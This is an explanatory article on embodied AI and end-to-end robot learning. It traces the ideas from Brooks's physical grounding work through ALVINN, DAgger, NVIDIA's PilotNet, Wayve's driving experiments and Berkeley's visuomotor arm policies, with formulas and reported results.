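# Embodied AI and end-to-end learned robots: the concept, its history since the first learned cars, and the evidence to 2026

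## What embodied AI and end-to-end learning mean

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a car, a robot arm or a humanoid. It turns camera images, joint angles and other sensor readings into movement. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the steps in between by hand, with one program to recognise objects, another to plan a path and a third to drive the motors. End-to-end learning replaces most of that chain with one trained system. Engineers supply examples or a measure of success, and training adjusts all the steps from sensor input to action together, so a mistake in the final movement can change how the system processes its camera images.

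Embodiment and end-to-end learning can exist separately. A conventional factory robot has a body but does not learn, and the best-known successes of end-to-end learning (speech recognition, image labelling and language models) do not involve a body.

### Two senses of "embodied"

In its older sense, "embodied" refers to the claim that intelligence depends on having a body. The newer sense is closer to a product category for machines controlled by learned models.

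Alan Turing compared machines with and without bodies in 1948. In *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Turing thought building a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but set the idea aside as too slow and impractical. Turing proposed working on games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics instead, and AI researchers spent much of the field's first decade on several of these.

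A few groups built mobile robots, including Shakey, made at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route in the model and only then moved. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) named this framework sense-model-plan-act. Such robots needed mostly static rooms that people had partly arranged for them, and they were very slow even with the most powerful computers available. Perception and model-building took most of the processing time.

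*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) had already set out an alternative, the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system needs representations connected to the physical world through sensors and motors. Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should look again instead of consulting a stored description. His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and took empty soda cans from desks. It had no central model, and its behaviour modules sent each other no messages. A laser-based can finder turned the robot until its arm faced the can. When the arm modules detected that the wheels had stopped, they began to search. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so the same reflex let Herbert take a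 can that a person handed to it.

In the 1991 paper Brooks gave two reasons why a body is critical. The first was that only a system with a body has shown it can deal with the real world, because the designer of a simulation can leave out the hard parts. The second was that symbols inside a program get their meaning only from a connection to physical experience. Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist at the University of Zurich, made a more mechanical argument, that the body itself does some of the work of control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) cites his research with colleagues on how mechanical structure and materials can reduce the work left to a central controller. For example, if a robot's fingertips are soft enough to mould to a cup, the controller can place them less precisely. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on Pfeifer and Josh Bongard for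 the finding that changing a robot's form can also change what it can perceive.

The older claim that intelligence needs physical grounding looks weaker, as a thesis about all intelligence, than it did in 1990. Oren Etzioni objected early, in *Intelligence without Robots*, that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them cost much less. Language models have since strengthened his objection. Even Brooks grants, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), that they became fluent without the physical grounding everyone had expected them to need. Not all roboticists are persuaded; Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) questions whether such fluency amounts to intelligence.

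The thesis looks much better as a claim about physical skill. *Physical AI* points out that a system can explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to estimate the glass's weight, notice that it has begun to slip, or adjust the grip. This gap is close to Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts relatively easily but struggle to match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

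Brooks offered an evolutionary reason for the same pattern. By his dates, single-celled life arose about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. Moving and sensing therefore took nearly all of that time to evolve, and reasoning came quickly once they were in place. The argument is suggestive, but how long an ability took to evolve is a loose guide to how hard it will be to engineer. Brooks also noted the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention because progress sped up once they existed. He replied that symbol-based robots performed worse than physically grounded ones, though this was evidence only about the robots of 1990.

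Industry uses the term without this philosophy. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), an account of a panel at an automotive engineering congress, uses it for AI systems that perceive, decide and act through a physical device. The driving company Wayve applies it to cars. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook developed from Stanford courses, treats "physical AI" as a synonym, but *Physical AI* distinguishes the two in borderline cases. Traffic lights that adapt to measured traffic act on the physical world but don't form a single body, while an agent in a simulated house has a kind of body but doesn't move anything real.

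Brooks's work is less directly connected to current robots than the shared vocabulary suggests. His group designed each of Herbert's reflexes, and Brooks wrote in a footnote to his 1990 paper that the work was "completely unrelated" to neural networks. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats his robots as a foundation for later thinking about control, not as an early form of today's pretrained models. Later researchers did keep his insistence on a continuous loop between sensing and acting.

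### The control loop and the policy

When a robot arm has to pick up a cup, its cameras and joint sensors provide an observation, o. The robot uses this to choose an action, a, such as moving the hand one centimetre forward with the fingers open. The motors carry out the action, the scene changes slightly, and the sensors provide a new observation. This cycle repeats many times before the arm lifts the cup.

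The policy is the function that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. The usual notation is

π(a | o),

the probability that the policy π assigns to action a when the observation is o. A probability is more useful here than a single fixed answer because several actions may be equally good: the robot can take the cup by the handle or by the rim. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* writes it in a fuller form:

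π_θ : (o_{t−k:t}, g_t) → a_{t:t+H−1}

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and o_{t−k:t} for the most recent observations up to time t. A single image may not be enough, for example when the robot's hand blocks the camera's view of the cup it is about to grasp. The symbol g_t is the instruction or current subgoal, such as "pick up the cup". The term on the right is an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions that the network predicts in one step.

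Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to obtain such a policy. A person performs the task many times, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records pairs of observations and actions. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, by minimising

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

over all recorded pairs i. This is ordinary supervised learning, as *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) notes, of the same kind that teaches a network to label photographs. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives its practical attractions: nobody has to define success as a number, and the robot does not have to explore by making risky random movements. One weakness appears when demonstrators differ. If half of them take the handle and half the rim, a network that outputs a single best guess may aim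 between the two and grasp neither. Another is that the recordings cover only situations that the demonstrators got into. A small error can take the robot somewhere they never went, where its next error is likely to be larger.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score. The robot tries actions, receives a reward r after each, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total,

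J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. For the cup, the reward might be 1 when the cup is upright and ten centimetres above the table, and 0 otherwise. If engineers know exactly how actions change the scene, they can compute good actions by planning; *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) places reinforcement learning where that knowledge is missing. Nobody has an exact equation for a rubber fingertip on a wet glaze. The method can discover movements that no human demonstrated, but it needs many trials, nearly all of the early ones fail, and a careless reward invites trouble (a reward for height alone would also pay for throwing the cup). Many projects therefore start with behaviour cloning and improve the result with reinforcement learning.

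### Modular and end-to-end designs

A modular system divides the task among separate programs. A perception module locates a cup in the image, 42 centimetres in front of the robot's base, with its handle to the left. A grasp planner selects a position for the fingers, a motion planner computes a path that avoids the kettle, and a controller moves the joints along that path. Engineers decide what data each program passes to the next.

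If the hand misses the cup, an engineer can compare the logged position with the real one. The engineer might find that it was three centimetres off because the cup is glass, which the depth camera measures poorly, and could then improve the detector without changing the motion planner. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists the same advantages for modular driving software: easier debugging, targeted improvements, and parts that engineers can replace independently.

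One drawback is that each interface passes on only the information somebody thought to include. If the grasp planner receives only the cup's position and orientation, it can't account for whether the cup is full or made of thin paper. Errors also carry over from one module to the next, because the planner has only the position it was given, even if that position is wrong. And engineers usually tune the perception module to find cups accurately, which is related to lifting them but isn't the same goal. In driving, the drawback Nebot and Berrio Perez emphasize most is the long tail, the practically endless supply of rare situations for which engineers would have to write rules.

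An end-to-end policy for the same cup takes images and joint angles as input and outputs hand movements. Training compares those movements with the demonstrations and passes the error back through the whole network to the first layers that process the image, so the network can develop whatever internal features help with the lift. If the demonstrators kept full cups level, it may learn to do so without anyone defining "full". Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are enthusiastic about the approach, say training can "in principle" find the intermediate representations best suited to the whole task. The qualification is needed because the data must contain the relevant cases. If no demonstration includes a full cup, end-to-end training gives no particular reason to expect the robot to keep one level.

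Finding faults is harder too. When this hand misses the cup, the engineer has the video, the commands and a very large number of weights, but no reported cup position to check. The engineer has to experiment by moving the cup, dimming the lights or trying a different colour. The usual repair is to record more demonstrations and train again, which can alter behaviour that was fine before, so the engineer also has to retest tasks that the repair wasn't meant to change. Gammelli and colleagues describe current practice as a spectrum between the two designs, and add that the underlying jobs still have to be done. An end-to-end robot still has to locate the cup in some way, even if no part of it is labelled "perception".

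### Degrees of "end-to-end"

In its strictest sense, "end-to-end" means one network with one loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The network for the cup would be trained only to reproduce the demonstrated movements.

Other systems keep recognisable parts and train them jointly. In driving, one part of the network may draw the lanes, another may forecast where pedestrians will go, and a third may choose the path. A typical training objective adds the goals together,

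L = L_action + λ₁L_perception + λ₂L_prediction,

with weights λ that engineers choose. The error in the action still adjusts every part, which is what makes the system end-to-end, but an engineer can also look at the lanes and forecasts. That recovers some of the readability of a modular design. It does not recover all of it: if the path-choosing part also receives unlabelled internal signals, a correct drawing of the lanes does not prove that the drawing determined the path.

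A separate question is where the learned part stops. Most robots that carry the label "end-to-end" still have a conventional motor controller underneath the policy. The policy might output target joint angles q*, and the controller then computes the torque for each motor with a formula such as

τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q̇,

where q is the present angle, q̇ its rate of change, and K_p and K_d are constants that engineers set. The formula pulls the joint towards its target like a spring and damps the motion. If the policy outputs hand positions instead, another hand-written step, inverse kinematics, first works out which joint angles would put the hand there. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that learned policies typically run at lower rates than these controllers. The robot stores the actions of a chunk in a buffer, sometimes with interpolated steps in between, so that the motors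 receive commands more often than the network produces them.

Engineers also choose the system's inputs. Brooks argued in 2025 that end-to-end learning "relies on humans specifying what the 'ends' are". In speech recognition, one of his examples, engineers typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands before any learning starts, using methods that telephone engineers had developed around human hearing. In the cup example, a team that installs cameras but no touch sensors has decided that the policy will have to infer slipping from images.

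### How a physical policy differs from a digital model

A robot's policy affects what it observes next, whereas a network that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. If the robot's hand nudges a cup, the next image shows the cup somewhere new, perhaps in a place that no demonstration covered. Such a difference between training and use is called a distribution shift, and a policy can cause one through its own actions. An open-loop test, which compares the policy's outputs with a recording, misses this because the recorded images stay the same whatever the policy does. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it observes next. A software agent also changes the files that it reads later, but it can usually restore an earlier version.

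Delay matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, whose answer is just as correct two seconds later. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a small drone of about 30 times a second for object detection, about 10 for path planning and often around 200 for the flight controller, which leaves the controller five milliseconds per cycle. A large network may take longer than one control cycle to compute an action. If a robot's hand moves at half a metre per second and the policy takes 200 milliseconds, the hand travels ten centimetres, more than the width of most cups, between the image and the action based on it.

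Some of a robot's mistakes are also permanent. Software developers can return a program to a saved state and run it again, but if a robot breaks a cup, a person has to sweep up before the next attempt. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* rates easy resets as routine for software agents but generally not established for embodied ones. A robot's planning therefore has to account for both how likely an action is to succeed and whether the robot could recover if it failed.

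The same physical limits apply to data and testing. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but no comparable record of motor commands exists, and video of human hands does not record the forces. Tests on a real robot run in real time, so a thousand one-minute attempts at the cup take one robot nearly 17 hours, not counting the time to put the cup back. Simulators can run many attempts in parallel and reset them instantly, so robotics researchers use them heavily, but how well a simulated grasp predicts a real one depends on how accurately the simulator models friction and contact.

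## 1988 to 2019: learning to drive from a camera

### ALVINN

Keeping a vehicle on a road is a fairly simple task for a learned policy, because the output can be a single number, the steering angle, and anyone who drives produces demonstrations by driving. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, used a small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) for this task. It steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that carried a camera, a laser range finder and several computers.

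The network Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* had 1,217 inputs. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels supplied 960 of them, using only the blue part of the colour signal because road and roadside differed most there. The range finder supplied another 256. The last input recorded whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Of these, 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and one represented the road's brightness in the current image. In training, the target was 1.00 for the correct direction, falling to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for the directions on either side. The correct direction was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead.

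This first version learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau wrote a program to draw them because he thought it too laborious to collect real images in enough variety. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A hand-written program from the same university drove the course twice as fast, on a faster computer, but its programmers had needed many months to reach that level of performance, while ALVINN trained in half an hour.

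The network began learning from a human driver in a later version, which Pomerleau presented in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* in 1991. This version had 960 camera inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs. A person drove at about four miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on each camera image and the person's steering at that moment.

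A driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it, so Pomerleau altered the images. Software shifted each one seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, moving the nearby pixels at the bottom more than the distant ones at the top to keep the perspective correct. It also adjusted the steering label to match. For example, if the person was driving straight ahead and the shifted image made the van appear half a metre too far right, the label became a gentle left turn. Each camera image thus gave 15 examples, the original and 14 shifted copies.

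Long straight stretches also caused a problem, because a network trained only on straight road for a while became worse at taking curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 examples. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten with the lowest error and five chosen at random, which gradually removed examples of the person steering badly. Trained this way, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, though each needed its own network. In *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, Pomerleau (1993) reported speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

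Later accounts often mix up these versions. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes ALVINN as having 30 hidden units and a range finder, and as learning from a human driver. Alex Waibel's lecture *ALVINN*, which covers Pomerleau's 1992 thesis, gives a weight count that implies four hidden units.

### Compounding error and DAgger

Pomerleau's shifted images were a practical fix for a general weakness of behaviour cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out how bad it can get.

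Suppose that a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations its teacher visited, that the drive lasts T steps, and that each bad step costs at most 1. If errors had no after-effects, the expected cost would be about εT. But a wrong action can take the car outside its training data, so in the worst case every later action is wrong too, and one early error can spoil up to T steps. Summing over all the steps at which the first error might happen gives a bound that grows with the square of T:

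J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

Here J is the expected total cost of a drive, π the cloned policy and π* the teacher. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be on the order of 0.001 × 100² = 10. So a policy that errs once in a thousand steps in situations its teacher encounters might err on a tenth of the steps when it drives itself. In the simplest model, where every step after the first error is also bad, the expected number of bad steps is about 5. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples that number.

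The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first drives, and a policy trains on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state that it reaches with the action that the expert would have taken. These new examples join all the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

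J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost is on the order of εT. In the example that is 0.1 instead of 10, up to constants. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The symbol ε_N also differs a little from ε. It measures the error of the best single policy over all the states visited during training, including awkward ones that may be harder to imitate, so the drop from 10 to 0.1 is a favourable case.

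Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer around a track floating in space in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, using a 25 by 19 pixel image. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 training rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

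DAgger is harder to use on a real car. A half-trained policy has to make mistakes on the road before the expert can label what it should have done, and someone has to keep the car from crashing. NVIDIA's engineers went back to training on altered images.

### DAVE-2

The chipmaker's project had a predecessor called DAVE, a model car 50 centimetres long. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it in 2003 as a six-month test of whether a network could learn to steer directly from sensor data. DAVE drove through junk-filled alleys, crashed about every 20 metres, and tended to steer towards the sun when it was low in the sky.

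Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, scaled the idea up to a full-size car. Their DAVE-2 network had about 250,000 adjustable weights in nine layers: one that normalised the image, five convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole picture) and three fully connected layers. It output 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so that driving straight corresponded to zero rather than an infinite radius. Training minimised the squared difference between its output and the human driver's value.

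The team recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow. For training they kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and included extra frames from curves. The recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras showed what the middle one would have seen if the car had drifted sideways. Software generated views from the positions in between and from a car pointing slightly the wrong way. The team labelled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. When the network drove, it used only the middle camera.

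Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that an early version on a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. It had learned to correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading. Adding rotated images fixed the problem.

To compare networks in simulation, the team counted an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds:

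autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%

Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore meant 90% autonomy. On real roads, they measured the share of time that the car steered itself, which was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. The car also drove ten miles of a multi-lane highway without a takeover. The human handled lane changes and turns from one road into another, which the 98% excludes, and the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control set the speed. If each takeover lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one every five minutes.

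The result was impressive mainly because the engineers had specified so little. They had not labelled the edges of any road, yet the network's first layers responded to the outline of an unpaved one. Later improvement was substantial but narrow. An early version of PilotNet, as the team renamed the system, averaged about 10 kilometres between takeovers in the centre lane of a New Jersey highway. By 2020 the average on highways was about 500 kilometres, excluding places where roads split or merge. The system could also be sensitive to small changes. Before a 2017 demonstration in Las Vegas, the engineers trained it on the course in rainy weather. It drove worse when the sun came out and left its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners, so the team had to retrain it on site.

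### Wayve's first experiments

Junctions remained a basic obstacle. At a fork, ALVINN's outputs could favour both branches at once, and the steering swung between them. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) explains that the camera image doesn't determine the right action when the driver could go either way. It proposes giving the network a command such as "turn left" as an extra input. The tests used a simulator and a one-fifth-scale truck.

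Wayve, a start-up in Cambridge, England, set out to do this with real cars in real traffic. Its founding idea was that better AI would solve self-driving, rather than more sensors and hand-written rules, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that co-founder Alex Kendall was convinced early on that one network should learn from raw data.

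Wayve's first published result used reinforcement learning and no demonstrations at all. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, put a network with random initial weights in control of a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, on a 250-metre private road. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was roughly the distance driven without help. One part of the network, the actor, chose the steering and speed. Another, the critic, estimated the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Training moved this estimate towards

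r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. It also moved the actor towards actions that the critic rated highly. While the human drove the car back to the middle of the lane, the on-board computer ran 250 training steps, which took about 25 seconds.

The car took 35 episodes and 37 minutes to learn directly from pixels, and still needed one takeover on the test drive. A second version, which first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, drove the whole road after 11 episodes and 15 minutes. The road did require steering, since a car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers. However, the speed limit was 10 kilometres per hour, and the team had tuned the method in a simulator beforehand. Kendall and colleagues also saw that the reward would not scale easily, because humans intervene less often as the policy improves,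 which leaves it less to learn from.

Wayve switched to imitation learning for city streets. *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on about 30 hours of driving, collected over six months in a European city. The network received camera images and a route command, and planned steering and speed. The team tested several versions over about 35 kilometres on two routes, each roughly a kilometre long, that were not in the training data.

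Most of the 30 hours showed the car driving nearly straight, and much of the rest showed it standing still. According to Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019), a model trained on such data without rebalancing drives straight at the average speed, because that is right most of the time. Hawke and colleagues sorted the examples into bins by steering angle and gave each bin a total weight proportional to its width, regardless of how many examples it held. If 95 frames fell in a "straight" bin and five in an equally wide "turning" bin, each turning frame would count 19 times as much as each straight one. They then balanced each bin by speed in the same way. Wayve found that this made the side-camera corrections used in earlier projects unnecessary.

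The best version used three cameras and averaged 306 metres between interventions, compared with 222 metres with one camera. A version that also received information about motion in the scene stopped behind another car in 81% of attempts, compared with 65% for a version without that information. These were early prototypes. New Atlas described jerky steering in a video of Wayve's car in Cambridge, where it never exceeded 11 miles per hour.

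Strict end-to-end training worked badly, which was awkward for a company committed to end-to-end learning. In the main versions, the vision layers had learned from other image datasets to judge depth and label objects, and the team froze them before training the rest, so steering errors did not change them. When the team trained the whole single-camera network from scratch, thirty hours of driving data weren't enough for it to learn both how to see and how to drive, and it went only 30 metres between interventions. It coped in the shade but did poorly in bright sunlight, probably because the training data came from winter and the tests took place in spring. This version covered less than a kilometre in total, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap between it and the main versions is large.

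### Failures of imitation

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had much more data and still found imitation insufficient. For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving and 20 times as much as NVIDIA had used for DAVE-2. They also made the task easier by having a separate perception system draw a map-like picture of the scene from above, with boxes for other road users, so the network only had to plan a path through it. Yet with pure imitation, the simulated car got stuck behind parked vehicles on narrow streets, or hit them, when it could have edged past.

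Their solution was to invent bad driving. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. Some of these invented paths left the road or ran into other cars, which real recordings almost never do. An additional loss penalised collisions:

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

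The sum covers every pixel of a picture W wide and H high. B is the predicted likelihood that the car will cover a pixel, and Obj is 1 at pixels occupied by another road user and 0 elsewhere, so the loss grows as the car's predicted position overlaps more with other road users. With these changes, the system drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. The method depended on the drawn picture because it is easy to move a box on a map, but in 2018 it was hard to produce a realistic camera image of a car about to crash.

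ChauffeurNet also had a problem that more recordings of the same kind of driving might not fix. One of its inputs was the car's recent path. In recordings, a car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When such a network drives, it never starts to slow the car, so the car doesn't stop. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples to make the network use other cues.

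de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the problem its name. They describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to watch for pedestrians instead and drives better with less information. In one experiment de Haan and colleagues took the Atari game *Pong* and printed the player's previous move on the screen. The policy that saw this number predicted the expert's moves better and played worse. They proposed training one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert a few questions.

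Engineers encountered versions of the problem before it had a name. Pomerleau fed random values into ALVINN's road-brightness input early in training, because the network would otherwise have copied that input to the matching output. Hawke and colleagues report that a policy given the car's current speed learns to repeat it, so a stationary car never starts moving. They added random noise to their motion inputs half the time.

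Researchers still disagree about the diagnosis, which affects whether more demonstrations would help. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the trouble usually comes from distribution shift combined with too little data and isn't specifically causal, unless the expert reacted to something the learner can't observe. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) identifies similar failures in driving and in robot arms, and calls them a "standing hazard of imitation learning". It notes that each has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert, as in DAgger. A cautious reading of the evidence from these driving projects is that extra recordings help only if they include situations in which the misleading cue and the real cause don't occur together.

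### Scores that did not predict driving

Such shortcuts raise a policy's score on recordings but make its driving worse, so open-loop tests can rank policies in the wrong order. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but drove about half as far in the game and had about twice as many collisions.

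Hawke and colleagues also found only weak agreement on real streets. The table compares four versions of their model. The open-loop error is the average difference from the human driver's steering and speed on recordings, balanced so that rare manoeuvres count.

| Version in Hawke and colleagues | Open-loop error (lower is better) | Metres per intervention (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
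| One camera | 0.0630 | 222 |
| Three cameras | 0.0706 | 306 |
| One camera, three quarters of the data | 0.0993 | 154 |
| One camera, pretrained vision, all layers trained on driving | 0.0946 | 26 |

The version with three cameras scored worse than the version with one but drove better. The version in the last row scored slightly better than the one above it but needed help about six times as often, though it drove only 260 metres in all. Very poor policies did tend to have high errors, and the team used the score to choose which networks to test in the car, but it could not replace those tests.

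In 2019, NVIDIA's team found that closed-loop simulation can mislead too. Its simulator replayed real video and warped each frame to show what the camera would have seen from wherever the network had steered. Scores in simulation kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. The warping assumed that the world was flat, which distorted lampposts and trees. The amount of distortion showed how far the simulated car was from the human's original path. Training had used the same kind of warping, so the networks had learned to steer in the direction that removed the distortion. Networks trained only to keep their lane even made perfect lane changes in simulation wherever the human driver had changed lanes, which was one clue to the problem.

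To confirm this, the engineers recorded one stretch of highway twice, with the human driving close to the left edge of the lane and then close to the right. A sound network would stay in the centre both times, but the affected ones often reproduced more than half of the human's offset. The engineers then replaced the human's path as the training target with lane centres marked by hand, which cut the reproduced offset to less than 5%. This fixed the fault, but the networks no longer learned from steering alone, as originally intended.

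### Why most companies stayed with modular systems

Most self-driving companies in 2019 had inherited a modular approach. Many of their leading engineers came from DARPA's driving competitions, especially the 2007 Urban Challenge, where competitors had detailed route points, precise satellite positioning and laser scanners that measured obstacles in three dimensions. Hawke and colleagues were building a learned alternative, but they called the modular approach more mature and said it did well on highways and in modern suburbs, where a team can list the situations that matter.

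The learned systems offered little reason to switch. In cities they drove only a few hundred metres between interventions, too little to remove the driver. PilotNet's 500 kilometres applied only to highways without splits or merges, and NVIDIA suggested using such a network as one component alongside other sensors and maps. Waymo kept perception separate so that its planner would need less data, could train on invented crashes and could be tested in simulation before it drove a car. Testing may have been the biggest obstacle, because a company with an end-to-end policy had no separate parts to check and no test on recorded driving that reliably showed whether a new version was safer than the last. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that methods for verifying robustness needed more work, and Wayve still called offline evaluation a key gap in 2019.

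Wayve continued because its single-camera network improved with more training data. The network averaged 44 metres between interventions with a quarter of the data, 67 with half, 154 with three quarters and 222 with all of it. Four results from one city could not show where the improvement would level off, and Wayve admitted that it didn't know. But 30 hours of driving was very little data, and the company could collect far more.

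## 2015 to 2022: robot arms and legs learn by trial and error

A robot arm is harder to train than a car that only has to steer, because it has to coordinate about seven joints while touching things. In 2015 there was also no large collection of recorded arm movements to copy, so many researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which robots learn by trial and error. They used real robots at first and simulators later.

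### From camera pixels to motor torques

Levine, Finn and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) whether a robot performs better if it learns vision and control together. They gave a two-armed research robot, the PR2, four tasks: hanging up a coat hanger, pushing a block through the matching hole of a shape-sorting cube, hooking a toy hammer's claw under a nail, and screwing the cap onto a bottle. The target's position varied by 10 to 20 centimetres, and many of the tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres.

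The network had about 92,000 weights. Three convolutional layers turned the camera image into a set of maps, each showing how strongly one learned visual feature responded at each pixel. The next step reduced every map to a single point. If a_ij is the response at the pixel with coordinates (x_ij, y_ij), the network computed

s_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ exp(a_kl), and then (x̄, ȳ) = Σ s_ij · (x_ij, y_ij),

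where the first sum runs over all pixels k, l of the map. This is an average position in which the strongest responses count most, so a map that responds to the edge of a bottle gives roughly the coordinates of that edge. Three more layers combined these points with the arm's joint readings and output a torque for each of its seven motors, with no conventional controller underneath.

Policies with more than about 100 weights were hard to train by ordinary trial and error, so the team used an indirect method called guided policy search. The robot's left hand held the target, such as the bottle, in a few known positions. For each position, a simple controller that was given the exact location learned the movement by trial and error. The network then learned to produce the same torques from camera images, without being told the location. The two steps alternated, and each time the simple controllers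 moved closer to the network's behaviour, so the training data covered situations the network would encounter. This addressed the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues had analysed. A policy took three to four hours to train, including only about 15 minutes of trials on the robot.

The table shows success rates with targets in new positions. For "Fixed vision features", the team used the same network design but trained the vision layers in advance to locate the object and did not change them afterward. For "Estimated position", the vision layers passed only their estimate of the object's position to the control layers, as in a modular system.

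| Task in Levine and colleagues | Trained together | Fixed vision features | Estimated position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coat hanger | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 92% | 83% | 0% |
| Toy hammer | 87% | 75% | 18% |
| Bottle cap | 83% | 58% | not reported |

The middle column makes this early direct evidence for end-to-end learning. ALVINN had shown that such a network could work. In this comparison, the design stayed the same, and the only difference was whether errors in the movement could change the vision layers. When they could, the network tracked more points on the objects that mattered and fewer in the background.

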